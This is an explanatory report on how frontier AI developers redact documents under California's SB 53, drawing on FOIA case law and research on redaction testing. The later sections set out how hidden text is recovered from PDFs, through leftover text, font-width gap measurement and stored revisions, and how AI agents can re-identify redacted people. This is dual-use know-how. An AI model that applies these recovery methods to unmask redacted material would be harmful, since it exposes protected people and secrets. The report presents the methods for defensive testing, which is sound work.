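The duty to give reasons applies "if a frontier developer redacts information in a document", not when it leaves information out from the start. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, and a transparency report must include "summaries" of assessments and their results. A developer may therefore be able to write in general terms and omit whatever is sensitive, without having to give a reason or keep the omitted information for five years.

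The bill's history supports this reading. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail", including their testing procedures. It also required them to publish the results of their risk assessments, not just summaries, and to disclose any limits they had placed on outside assessors. The enacted law contains none of these requirements.

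In a letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups welcomed the reduction in detail. They also argued that requiring reasons for redactions was "less effective" than not requiring sensitive information at all. Legislators kept the redaction clause, but looser wording elsewhere gave the groups much of what they wanted.

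The best argument against the omission reading comes from the act's definitions. A framework is the developer's "documented technical and organizational protocols", and the developer must write it, comply with it and publish it. If employees follow a 60-page framework and the company publishes only 20 pages of it, the company has arguably redacted the other 40, even though it blacked out no text. The full act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, which include greater transparency.

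The company could reply that the 20 pages are the framework and the other 40 are internal manuals. That would be more convincing if the two had always been separate documents than if the company's lawyers had made the short version by deleting paragraphs from the long one. The omission reading therefore seems sound for details that were never in the framework, but doubtful for text cut from it.

Even where the reading holds, a developer can't omit a whole topic. A framework with nothing about the security of unreleased weights lacks a required item, and one whose only statement on the subject is "we take security seriously" hardly describes an approach. The rule for results is even stricter. If a model exceeded the developer's danger threshold, a report that left this out would not be a summary of the results.

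The ban on misleading statements also limits what a developer can leave out. An omission is not itself a statement, but it can make the remaining text misleading. For example, a report might say that outside experts "reviewed the model before release" but leave out that they advised against releasing it. The sentence would be true, but most readers would find it reassuring. The developer couldn't fix this by deleting the sentence, because the report must cover the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

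Outsiders will struggle to find omissions. *Silent Revision* (2026) examined a related problem, developers' changes to their published safety frameworks. Readers could not identify two-thirds of the material changes from the developers' own accounts, and the changes they would miss were more often ones that loosened a framework. The paper cautions against inferring a developer's intent from its silence about a change. Readers can find those changes by comparing two versions, but when a detail was missing from the start, they have no earlier version that includes it.

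*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that companies base public disclosures about their internal models on the confidential reports they already send to the state, redacting sensitive contents. If a company marks each redaction, readers can at least see where it withheld something.

California may eventually allow less room for omission. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces as it implements the law. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" will make it harder to argue that the law there permits omissions.

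### Why trade secrets cover so much

A developer can redact a trade secret with only a competitor in mind, whereas redacting for cybersecurity or public safety requires it to envisage an attacker or a danger to the public. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, explains that almost any information can qualify as a trade secret if the company keeps it secret and its secrecy makes it commercially valuable. Examples include training data, system prompts, research ideas and business strategies. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability could be a trade secret.

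Hattingh's list also includes knowledge of what does not work, which could cover some of the information the public most needs. If a developer spent months on a safeguard that failed, it could argue that the failure is a trade secret because a competitor could save time by learning of it.

Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a new and highly efficient testing procedure. The developer may have to redact the whole description rather than just the smallest part, because a competitor could rebuild the procedure from even a one-sentence summary of its basic premise.

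The developer could still publish evidence that the test works, such as how often it agreed with a slower, published procedure across 20 older models. People can check one thermometer against another without knowing how either is built. But the agreement rate would not show what kinds of danger the new test misses, and readers might need the description of the test for that. Hattingh similarly argues that, in safety testing generally, a high-level account is sometimes not enough to convey the risk.

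Companies also have reason to claim more secrecy than they are entitled to. Courts often decide whether something is a trade secret only when somebody sues, so a developer with an arguable claim can redact the information and may never have to prove the claim. Hattingh cites fracking companies that claimed secrecy for their chemicals and cigarette makers that claimed it for their ingredients. Hattingh proposes several reforms, including an exception for information the public needs.

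Until the law changes, the developer's own reviewers are the main check on redactions. They can ask which competitor would act differently after reading the passage, and what that competitor would gain. If nobody can answer, the passage is probably not a trade secret, even if the company would prefer to keep it private.

### Secrets that belong to someone else

The trade secret ground in SB 53 covers "the frontier developer's trade secrets", so the laboratory in the biology example can't rely on it to protect its task. Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, notes that developers often use other companies' proprietary information under confidentiality agreements. Developers could break an agreement by publishing too much, or the law by redacting too much.

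Martinez suggests that a developer might redact such material under the ground for complying with "any federal or state law", but considers it unclear which justifications would be enough. The answer may depend largely on why the material is confidential. If the task is the laboratory's trade secret, publishing it without permission could violate trade secret law, so the ground fits well.

The ground applies less clearly if the only obstacle is a contract. A private agreement is not itself a law, even though the laboratory could sue for breach. If it counted as one, any developer could create a right to redact by signing a confidentiality agreement. The act's exception for conflicting contracts covers only those with federal government entities, which suggests that legislators did not intend private contracts to override the duty to publish.

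Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law compels. In the biology example, that would let the developer report how far the laboratory was involved, which SB 53 requires, but it might not let the developer name the task, because the law doesn't require that. Leaving the name out is therefore safer than publishing it or looking for a ground to redact it.

Martinez advises companies to write specific exceptions for these disclosures into their agreements and to consider requiring notice before publication. They should do this before testing starts, while the laboratory can still object. A developer should also be wary of using an agreement to keep an evaluator's criticism out of its report, because it can't truthfully blame the evaluator for secrecy that the developer requested.

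### Removing too much or too little

A developer can lift an unnecessary redaction at any time, but it can't take back a secret once people have copied the document. This is a good reason to withhold a passage when in doubt if the possible harm is a biological attack or a stolen model, but a much weaker one if a competitor might save a few weeks of work. Reviewers may be too cautious in both cases, because a manager will notice a leaked secret but may never hear from a reader who couldn't understand the redacted description of a test.

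Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out that SB 53 requires companies to describe what they are doing rather than prove that it works. Heavy redaction is especially harmful under such a law, because without the specifics readers have little more than the company's assurance.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* is more optimistic. It accepts that developers could understate risks when outsiders can't check their reports, but argues that they have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. That seems right for specific claims, but if the important part of a claim is redacted, someone has to obtain the unredacted text before they can show that it was wrong.

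A second invented passage, this time from a draft framework, shows how a developer might balance these costs:

> Twelve engineers can copy the model weights. Each copy needs a second engineer's approval, except during overnight maintenance, when engineers can approve their own copies. We review the copying log every month. An outside firm tests these controls every year. In May it found two faults, and one is still not fixed.

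If the developer published all of this, a thief would learn when to strike and that there was at least one fault to find. But if the developer redacted the whole paragraph, readers could not tell whether it had any controls on copying.

The passage answers the item on securing unreleased weights, and the relevant ground for redaction is cybersecurity. The developer can give the number of engineers as a range. Deleting the maintenance exception would leave a false statement that every copy needs a second engineer's approval, so the developer should keep the word "except" and redact what follows.

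The test findings are different, because SB 53 doesn't list security test results among the contents of a framework. The developer can leave them out, but readers might then assume that the controls passed. The developer could avoid this by never publishing the findings, good or bad, and saying so. Its silence would then not depend on the results, just as the database's refusal is decided without using the answer.

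The result would be:

> Between 10 and 49 engineers can copy the model weights. Each copy needs a second engineer's approval, except [redacted]. We review the copying log every month. An outside firm tests these controls every year, and we never publish its findings.

The developer would still have to check each remaining sentence against what it knows. For example, if the unfixed fault is that the log misses some copies, the developer would need to change the sentence about monthly reviews, because it would give false reassurance.

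A thief can also see that the approval rule has an exception. The developer could hide the exception only by dropping the rule from the document or describing it so vaguely that readers learned little. The developer would do better to end the overnight exception before publication and print the sentence in full.

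## Wording the public justification

A developer has to explain its redactions in writing. US federal agencies have written similar explanations for decades under the 1966 Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request an agency's records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, such as those for trade secrets and national defense, and it must give reasons for whatever it withholds. For agencies and AI developers alike, it can be hard to give a reason detailed enough to be useful without disclosing the withheld information.

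### The itemised index

In 1972 the Civil Service Commission refused to give Robert Vaughn, a law professor, its reports on how federal agencies managed their staff, citing three exemptions. When Vaughn sued, the Commission's only evidence about the contents was a sworn statement from an official who believed the reports were exempt. The trial judge accepted it, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected it in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973). The court sent the case back and set the procedure that American courts still use in such cases.

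The court's first concern was that only the government knew what the reports contained. The Commission had described them as personal, and Vaughn, who could not check this, could only argue that such reports were unlikely to hold much personal information. A judge could read them in private, but they probably ran to many hundreds of pages, and nobody who wanted them released would be there to question the government's account.

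The court also thought the existing procedure rewarded agencies for claiming too much. An agency lost very little by refusing a request. It could claim broad exemptions for a large set of documents, show the judge a few passages that were clearly exempt, and hope the judge would accept the rest without checking.

The court told agencies to divide a document into parts and state which exemption applied to each part and why. The result became known as a Vaughn index. With one, a requester can concede the strong exemption claims and contest the weak ones, so the judge needs to examine only the disputed parts.

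The court said that agencies could leave out of the index facts that would compromise the withheld information, and could ordinarily write the analysis without much reference to the document's own language. But it gave no sample entry, so agencies had to work out for themselves how much detail would allow their justifications to be tested without revealing what they were withholding.

### What counts as a reason

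Agencies have to produce a Vaughn index only after someone sues. Before a lawsuit, FOIA requires them to tell the requester their decision "and the reasons therefor", but it doesn't specify how good the reasons must be. In *The Agency Obligation to Explain Redactions*, Foster (2026) argues that the reasons must be good enough for a reasonable requester to evaluate the agency's claim. Foster is a lawyer at the Department of War, writing in a personal capacity.

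Part of the argument is textual. Congress used the phrase "reasons therefor" more than 300 times in federal law to make officials explain themselves, and Foster finds it hard to believe that an empty reason would satisfy all those provisions. The best reply is that Congress wrote "specific reasons therefor" in at least seven other places and left out "specific" here. The same dispute could arise over the words "character and justification" in California's SB 53, which are undefined.

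Foster also argues that an official who has to write down a real reason is more likely to notice if there isn't one, and will find it harder to substitute a different reason later. Foster adds that a requester who understands the claim can decide whether a lawsuit is worth the cost.

Two invented letters in the article show the difference. Both answer a request for everything a contractor submitted on a project. The bad letter says that the records "contain confidential commercial information" and cites the exemption. The good one says that three documents list the contractor's vendors and subcontractors, that the lists are commercial because they concern how the contractor carried out the project, that the contractor has never published them, and that the agency promised to keep them confidential.

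The requester can test the good letter, because its claim fails if the list of subcontractors is on the contractor's website. The letter does confirm that the contractor used subcontractors and that the lists fill three documents, but neither fact is likely to hurt anyone. It doesn't explain what a rival could do with the lists, because a reader can guess that a rival might approach the same suppliers.

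According to Foster, agencies routinely send letters like the bad one and explain themselves properly only when sued. The federal government received about 1.5 million requests in fiscal year 2024, and requesters filed 889 lawsuits in calendar year 2024, or roughly one for every 1,700 requests. Judges therefore rarely see an agency's reasons, but these figures don't measure how often the reasons are bad, because agencies grant many requests in full and people have other grounds for not suing, such as the expense.

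The direct evidence of boilerplate is weaker. Foster cites court decisions that criticized agencies, including a 2024 case in which a judge found the Department of Veterans Affairs' explanation "conclusory" and "boilerplate", but cases that reach a judge are not a fair sample. Foster also asked three agencies for their guidance on how fully to explain redactions. One declined to process the request, one sent two documents that did not answer the question, and one found nothing. These responses suggest a lack of guidance but don't show how many letters are inadequate, and Foster accepts that many agencies already explain their redactions thoroughly.

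Foster concedes that the proposed standard would apply with less force to national security information, and that in some national security cases and criminal investigations, any detail at all would undermine the secret. An AI developer's explanation of how it guards its model weights will often be closer to those cases than to the contractor's list of suppliers. In other cases, Foster still wants agencies to describe sensitive facts "at a higher level of generality".

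### Laws that excuse an agency from explaining

FOIA, in *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* of the U.S. Code, requires an agency to mark how much it deleted from a record and under which exemption, at the place of the deletion if technically feasible. An agency that refuses a request must also try to estimate how much it withheld. The law excuses agencies from either duty when fulfilling it "would harm an interest protected by the exemption".

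The number of pages withheld could reveal what a redaction protects. For example, a company might ask the police for any files about itself. If the police replied that 4,000 pages were exempt, the company would learn that it was under a long investigation, even if the reply gave no other details.

Congress went further in three situations, allowing agencies to treat records as though FOIA did not cover them. One is an ongoing criminal investigation whose target doesn't know about it. The other two concern informants and certain FBI intelligence files. The requester may see no sign that anything is missing. But each agency must report every year how many times it has used this power, so the public can learn how common the practice is without learning about any one case.

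The text of the duty to give reasons makes no exception for reasons that would reveal the redacted information. Courts have accepted since *Vaughn* that an explanation need not disclose what an exemption protects, and agencies rely on that instead.

Under section 17 of the UK's *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, a public authority that refuses a request must say so, name the exemption and, unless it is already apparent, state why the exemption applies. Section 17(4) excuses the authority from explaining why to the extent that the explanation would itself disclose exempt information, but not from naming the exemption.

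California's clause has no such minimum. The British test is also stricter because it depends on whether the explanation would disclose something exempt. A California developer could cite a looser concern, such as drawing attention to a subject.

The European Union also requires its institutions to explain refusals, but lets them explain less when a document is classified, because the reasons must not harm the interests being protected. The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Sison v Council* (2007). The EU had imposed anti-terrorism sanctions on Jose Maria Sison, who asked the Council of the EU for the documents behind its decision and the names of the states that had supplied some of them. The Council refused both requests in a few lines. The court upheld the refusals and accepted the brief reasons.

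EU law sets a higher standard for ordinary documents. The *Access Info Europe Case Note* explains that an institution's reasons should show how the risk is real and reasonably foreseeable. The note concerns information that the Council fought in court to keep secret, although it had been publicly available since November 2008. Readers could therefore have checked the Council's reasons against the published text, which is seldom possible.

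### Refusing to say whether a record exists

Sometimes the secret is that a record exists. In 1975 newspapers reported that a supposed research ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, was really working for the US government, and that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had tried to stop journalists from publishing the story. The journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the agency for its records of those attempts.

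If the CIA had replied that the records were classified, it would have confirmed that it had contacted the press about the ship and therefore had an interest in the ship. According to the Office of Government Information Services (2024), which oversees how agencies apply FOIA, the CIA instead said it could "neither confirm nor deny" that the information existed, but that if it did, it would be classified. People now call this a Glomar response.

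In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit compared the agency's refusal to confirm or deny that it had records to withholding a document that said either "Yes, we have records" or "No, we do not". The agency must then justify withholding that answer, separately from any records there may be.

A neither-confirm-nor-deny reply hides whether records exist only if the agency also gives it when it has none. If the CIA said "no" whenever it had no records and refused to answer whenever it had some, every refusal would reveal that records exist. A refusal to answer a query can expose a number in a statistical database for the same reason.

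The trial judge had decided Phillippi's case after reading two sealed government statements that her lawyers never saw. The appeals court accepted that judges may sometimes have to do this, since there may be no other evidence to examine. But it said the judge could turn to secret evidence only if necessary, and only after the agency had published a statement explaining its position in as much detail as possible and Phillippi had been given a chance to question it.

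Judge MacKinnon dissented. A separate statute already protected the CIA's functions from disclosure, and he thought the majority's procedure would force the agency to reveal top secret information in order to protect it.

Later events support the majority's view, at least in this case. The government had already released papers about the ship in a tax dispute in Los Angeles, which made its original position hard to maintain. After the case returned to the trial court, the new Carter administration dropped the neither-confirm-nor-deny reply and in May 1977 acknowledged the government's role, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Phillippi v. CIA*.

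### When harmless details add up

An agency can also withhold a detail that reveals nothing by itself by arguing that an adversary could combine it with others. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. David Pozen, then a law student, examined it in a 2005 note for the Yale Law Journal. In the abstract, which appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he calls the theory "essentially valid" but argues that agencies have used it in ways that nobody can disprove.

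The mosaic argument is valid because people do combine facts. In the WNYC Studios radio interview *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen said that people make such mosaics whenever they receive information. But he also pointed out that the argument could extend to almost anything, and that a requester can hardly rebut a claim about what unknown adversaries might do in unknown ways.

Pozen found *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft* the most troubling example. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the government closed a whole category of deportation hearings to the press, arguing that scraps of information from them might help terrorists. The court accepted this argument for the category without considering what would come out in any particular hearing.

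In a second case, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, the court ruled against the government instead. A reporter wanted summary statistics on how the FBI used a power to search property without immediately telling the target. The government argued that adversaries who knew the pattern of use could adjust their behaviour. The court did its own analysis, found the argument too weak and ordered the release. Pozen said at the time that it was the only FOIA case the government had lost on a mosaic claim.

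*Gerstein* matters to AI developers because many of them will want to hide how often they carry out certain checks. A suspect can learn very little from national statistics about whether agents have searched his house, but a thief who knows the schedule for checking a company's servers can estimate roughly how long a theft could go unnoticed. A developer therefore has a better argument for hiding its schedule than the government had for hiding its statistics, as long as it can explain how a thief would use the schedule.

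### Whether these limits invite abuse

Under all of these rules, outsiders have to trust the organization that wants to keep the secret. An agency with something embarrassing to hide can claim that any explanation would be dangerous, and the less it explains, the harder that claim is to dispute. The ACLU of DC's page *Connell v. CIA* (2023), about a lawsuit over one such refusal, describes the case as a misuse of the Glomar response.

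Courts have answered this objection in several ways. Under *Phillippi*, an agency has to explain as much as it can in public before it may speak to the judge alone. An agency also can't refuse to confirm what it has already confirmed. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) reports that the CIA lost its claim that it could neither confirm nor deny having records on drone strikes, because the agency had itself acknowledged having them.

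This rule applies only to official statements. EPIC, a privacy group, lost its case against the National Security Agency despite widespread news reports of the partnership it was asking about. In a later case, described by FOIA Wiki, a court held that President Trump's tweets about an investigation did not count as confirmation because he was reacting to press reports, not government documents. An adversary learns more from an official confirmation than from a rumour, though the distinction may frustrate requesters.

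Since 2016, Congress has allowed an agency to withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. As FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* explains, courts expect agencies to examine the particular harm, and in 2022 the Attorney General told agencies to address the standard in their letters to requesters.

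Judges also reject incomplete explanations. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that the FBI had not adequately explained how it had handled a request for its files on the mosaic theory. In 1982 the FBI's director had described a test called "Operation Mosaic", in which the bureau looked at what seemingly innocuous FOIA releases might reveal, as Judge Williams recalled in an opinion decades later.

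These checks are weakest in national security cases, where secrecy matters most. Foster notes that courts usually rule for the government in those cases without reading the records or letting the requester question officials. All of the checks also depend on a requester who can sue. Under the state AI laws only an Attorney General can sue, so for most redactions the published note is the only explanation anyone outside the company will see.

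### Five notes for one redaction

Suppose that a developer's draft framework contains this invented sentence:

> We review the log of access to the model weights every 30 days.

The developer also knows something that isn't in the document. It has no automatic alarm, so if someone copied the weights, the next review would be its first chance to notice. It decides to publish this:

> We review the log of access to the model weights [redacted].

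The developer could explain the gap in any of these ways:

| Note | What an attacker learns | What an honest reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Cybersecurity." | Almost nothing beyond the visible sentence | That cybersecurity is a permitted ground |
| 2. "Security information, withheld to protect our cybersecurity." | Almost nothing more | Almost nothing more, since the gap could hold a schedule, a name or the result of a failed review |
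| 3. "How often we review the log, withheld to protect our cybersecurity." | That the document gives a frequency, which the sentence already suggests | Whether a thief could use a frequency, and whether the developer has published it elsewhere |
| 4. "How often we review the log, withheld because an intruder could time a theft to fall between reviews." | That there are gaps between reviews, and that the developer thinks a theft during one might go unnoticed | The same, and whether the developer's account of the harm makes sense |
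| 5. "How often we review the log, withheld because reviews are weeks apart and no alarm would warn us, so an intruder who struck just after a review could be gone before the next." | When to strike, roughly how much time there is, and that no alarm will sound | Nearly everything, including that the control is weak |

Note 2 is longer than note 1 but hardly more informative, because "security information" only repeats the ground for the redaction. Note 2 resembles Foster's bad letter. If a developer publishes note 2 when it could safely have written note 3, it has not given all that California's clause requires.

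Note 3 identifies the missing fact. It would read the same if the interval were an hour or a year, so the wording gives an attacker no reason to prefer one guess to another. However the note is worded, the decision to redact may still give an attacker a clue if careful companies are more likely than careless ones to publish their schedules.

An honest reader who learns from note 3 that the frequency is missing can work out why a thief would want it. They can look for the figure in the company's other publications, and ask why the company hides its schedule if its rivals publish theirs. They can also object that a range, such as "at least once a quarter", would have been safe to publish.

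An attacker who has read many frameworks might take Note 4 as a hint that this company depends on its reviews, because a company with a reliable alarm would have less reason to write it. The note adds little for honest readers, who have probably thought of the timing problem already.

The choice between notes 3 and 4 depends on what else is in the document. If readers can already learn from the framework that reviews happen at intervals and that an alarm runs all the time, the extra words in note 4 would reveal nothing new, and the developer should include them.

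Note 5 is worse than publishing the redacted words, "every 30 days", because an attacker would learn about the alarms from the note but not from those words. Someone who writes reasons carefully, with the whole security system in mind, can easily make this mistake. If a lawyer asks an engineer why the text is sensitive, the answer will probably be note 5.

### The drafting rule

The example suggests that a developer should describe the type of information and the interest that the redaction protects, but not how someone could use the information to do damage. Foster's good letter follows nearly the same pattern. It identifies lists of suppliers and explains why the exemption covers them, but does not describe what a rival would do with them.

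A developer can safely describe the type of redacted information by naming the question the hidden text answers, without giving the answer. For example, "how often we review the log" is safer than "the long gaps between reviews", which gives away part of the answer, and "results of the access review" is safer than "faults found in the access review". The wording must still be true, and it must not reassure. "Our regular review schedule" would be a poor choice for a company that keeps missing its reviews, because it could break the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

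Sometimes even naming the type of information redacted would reveal the secret. For example, a developer might keep a fake copy of its weights on its network, so that anyone who tries to steal it sets off an alarm. A note reading "details of our decoy weights" would ruin the trap. The developer can instead describe the passage as "details of how we detect theft". Readers would expect any large developer to have ways of detecting theft, so this description doesn't point to the decoy. It is vaguer than the description of the log reviews, but the developer could explain why to an Attorney General.

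The rule about mechanisms has an exception when readers can't see how the type of information relates to the interest being protected. Suppose a developer hides the number of people who took part in a safety test and writes, "Number of participants, withheld as a trade secret." Many readers will find this absurd, since a headcount doesn't look like a trade secret. If the real reason is that competitors could work out the test's cost from the number, the developer should say so. That explanation doesn't help anyone steal or build anything, and readers need it to judge the claim, which they may well find weak.

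A developer needs to take more care when it claims that several harmless details would be harmful together. Pozen's criticism suggests that the developer should at least know which details combine and what they would reveal. Publishing that list would show readers how to assemble the mosaic, so it belongs in a confidential justification, along with the mechanism of harm, if the developer has someone to send it to.

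A developer that makes many redactions may want to use codes. FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices* describes agencies that split an exemption into categories, explain each category once and mark each deletion with its category's code. An AI developer might define "S1" as "how often we carry out a security check" and "S2" as "names of security suppliers". But the categories have to be narrow. Foster quotes a federal appeals court that found it insufficient for an agency to cite codes and then give "a generic explanation" of what they meant.

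Codes also let the developer write the wording before it knows what it will have to hide. But it should publish the whole list from the start, including codes it isn't using. If "S9: faults awaiting repair" first appears in this year's edition, readers will know that such faults came up this year.

In rare cases, even marking a redaction would reveal too much. A developer might run classified tests for a government that wants their existence kept secret. A standing sentence such as "We do not say whether we carry out classified work" can protect that secret if the developer adopts it before the first test and keeps it in every edition. If the developer had also cut a passage from the framework, it is doubtful whether the sentence would satisfy California's clause, which requires a description of the redaction. The developer would have to argue that the concerns behind the redaction permitted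 nothing more specific.

The rule keeps the public from getting information it has good reason to want. Only the last of the five notes would have revealed that this company might take weeks to notice the theft of its weights. A developer with excellent security and one with poor security can both truthfully print note 3, so readers need the hidden text or other evidence to tell them apart.

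## Testing a redacted document before publication

A developer can test a redacted document and the notes explaining its redactions before anyone outside the company reads them. Even organizations that redact documents routinely may have no written rules for doing so. For *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*, Chen (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 44 British public authorities, and half replied that they had no formal redaction policy.

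The easiest checks should come first, because measuring what a redaction note reveals is of little use if readers can copy the hidden words out of the file.

### Checking that the text is gone

The most basic redaction failure is a black box drawn over text that is still in the file, where anyone can copy and paste it. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023) tested 11 popular tools for redacting PDFs and found two that left the text in place. Both makers have since fixed the fault. The researchers also searched an archive of about 10 million US court documents and found 6,541 names that readers could recover this way.

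In December 2025 the US Justice Department released thousands of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and readers soon claimed to have recovered hidden text. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* describes how copying and pasting revealed redacted text in some documents. In *A case study in PDF forensics*, Wyatt (2025) traced several such reports to court exhibits that the department had already published, and found no recoverable text in the main release.

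But the files did contain information that was not visible on the page. A PDF can store earlier revisions because some programs save changes by adding them to the end of the file, leaving the original content in place. In these revisions, Wyatt found a record, not displayed by ordinary PDF programs, of the software the department had used. The record was harmless, but a developer that saved its redactions as a revision could leave the unredacted draft in the file.

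The tester should copy all the text from the exact file that the company will publish into a plain document and search it for the hidden words. The tester should then inspect the file's properties, comments and stored revisions with at least two forensic tools, because simple searches miss the compressed parts of a PDF, and Wyatt found that two common tools disagreed about basic properties of the same files. Creating a new file from text that never contained the hidden words is safer still.

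### Measuring the gap

Even when the words have been removed, the size of the gap can identify them. Letters in most fonts have different widths, so only some words fit a given gap. In Times New Roman, "martian", "templar" and "mineral" are equally wide, but "cat" is much narrower.

Microsoft Word makes the problem worse because, when it saves a PDF, it shifts letters by tiny amounts to correct rounding errors that build up along the line. The positions of the visible letters after a redaction therefore depend partly on the letters it hides, and many redaction tools preserve those positions.

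Bland and colleagues measured the leak with a guessing game. They took text from New York Times articles, inserted each name from a long list in turn, redacted it and recorded which names produced an identical page. The attacker then guesses the most common name that fits. With a list of about 150,000 American surnames in 10-point type, the attacker would be right this often:

| Font | Letters in their default positions | PDF saved from Word 2007–2016 |
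|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman | 28% | 59% |
| Arial | 28% | 58% |
| Calibri | 66% | 81% |

The attack was less successful on real documents. The researchers tried it on 711 redacted names from freedom of information releases, and more than half matched nothing on their list. Among the rest, the median redaction left 494 candidates, and only three left a single name. They also tried it on nine redacted nationalities, using a list of only 509 entries, and narrowed five of them to one answer.

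Redactions in AI frameworks rarely cover surnames, but they often cover facts with few plausible answers. In the invented sentence about reviewing the access log, a black box as wide as "every 30 days" would rule out "every week". It would not rule out "every 90 days", because digits are the same width in most fonts. For the same reason, a box over "12" shows that the number has two digits.

The developer can avoid all of this by replacing the hidden words in its source document with a marker of fixed size, such as "[redacted]", before it creates the PDF. Bland and colleagues think this is probably the only perfectly secure method. Courts and agencies may not be free to alter a record this way, but a developer publishing its own framework usually is. Converting the pages to images helps less. In a small experiment, names still fell into about 250 distinct gap widths after conversion, compared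 with about 2,000 before.

### Inferring the hidden text from the rest

A reader may also work out a hidden fact from the sentences around it. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tests how well language models prevent this. Its 514 real texts are mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state. The researchers listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from the texts, marked those that a secrecy policy covered, and asked 11 models to redact the marked facts. Another model then judged which facts a reader could still infer.

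When the models masked individual words, they removed only 36 to 52 percent of the sensitive facts. Rewriting the text removed more of these facts but also destroyed more of the text. The most thorough rewriter removed 80.9 percent of the sensitive facts but kept only 37.6 percent of the harmless ones. A careful human would probably mask better than these models, which chose words by matching them to the policy. The models date from 2025. Newer ones may redact better, but they may also be better at inferring what someone else has redacted.

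The judge missed 1.45 percent of the facts in the original texts and wrongly found 2.62 percent of them after the researchers had removed the evidence. It may also have memorized the emails during training. A developer avoids this problem when testing an unpublished document.

Developers can test a redacted document by writing each fact they want to protect as a short statement and asking several people or models whether the document supports it. They should decide in advance what counts as a failure. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), for example, a model guesses the firm, industry and date from a masked company document, which passes only if the model gets both the firm and the date wrong.

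How much a model can infer from a redacted document depends heavily on the text. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), redaction did almost nothing to hide identities that could be inferred from context, as in "a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor". A judge model still identified the person or organization in at least 95 percent of cases, but the test used only 20 samples and a small judge model. By contrast, *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites research that found a low risk of re-identification in well-anonymized Swiss court cases.

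Chen cites a model, RedactBuster, that identified the type of removed text with 98.5 percent accuracy. This should worry AI developers less than it might a court, since the public justification for a redaction normally includes the type anyway.

Models can also look for passages that staff forgot to redact. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) scored 35 models from 0 to 1 on how precisely they covered personal information in 200 documents. The leading general-purpose models averaged 0.71 overall and 0.81 on a subset of 48 documents, where the pooled decisions of human participants scored 0.77. *PRvL* (2025) also reports high accuracy for models that redact personal data.

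The 85 participants in the *RedactionBench* study redacted 89 percent of the items that the researchers considered sensitive in any setting, but only 48 percent of the items whose sensitivity depended on context. Some people hid nearly all of the context-dependent items, while others hid hardly any. Whether a security schedule is sensitive also depends on context, so a model that finds every phone number may be little help in deciding whether to redact one, and two human reviewers may well disagree.

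### Comparing the document with others

A passage that a company hides in one document may be visible in another. The German broadcaster DW reported that redactions across the Justice Department's Epstein audio files were inconsistent and revealed sensitive information.

For each redaction, the tester should write down the question that the hidden text answers, then look for the answer elsewhere. Searching only for the hidden words would miss a document that gives the same fact in different ones. The tester should repeat the search of papers, system cards and job advertisements that staff made when choosing what to redact, and also check:

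- earlier editions of the framework, including copies in web archives;
- transparency reports for the company's other models;
- documents for other jurisdictions, especially New York, where the law asks for more detail;
- court papers, since a lawsuit may have forced the company to disclose something;
- talks by the company's staff and papers from its outside evaluators.

Details that the developer leaves visible can lead a reader to another document that contains the redacted information. In the invented biology report, the developer redacted the step where the model was most useful but left in the 40 graduates and the 12-point gap. If the outside laboratory later published a paper with the same two numbers, a reader could use them to find the paper and look up the step.

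*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) showed that AI agents can do this kind of matching. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with scientists about their work. The researchers gave an agent details from 33 of the interviews, and it appeared to identify nine scientists by searching the web. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so the true number is uncertain. Across their experiments the agent cost between $1 and $4 per person, so a developer could afford to run a similar search on every redaction.

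*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) lists details that can connect a text to a published project, including sequences of methods, named software and unusual combinations of experiments. A tester can search for these details and for exact phrases from the document. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) presents a method meant to stop people from finding a document's source by searching for its wording. The method rephrases the passages that would reveal the source.

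### Measuring what the note adds

These checks can expose a hidden fact without showing whether the public justification helped reveal it. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a reason for each redaction. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an old model, to reconstruct the hidden text, and it recovered less than a tenth of the hidden words exactly. They did not compare its success with and without the reasons. Counting only exact words also misses some leaks, since an attacker who correctly guessed "about once a month" would get no credit if the hidden text was worded differently.

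A better test divides readers into two groups at random. One group gets only the redacted document, and the other also gets the note giving the reason for the redaction. Both groups choose the hidden fact from a fixed list, and the difference in their accuracy measures how much the note helps readers identify it.

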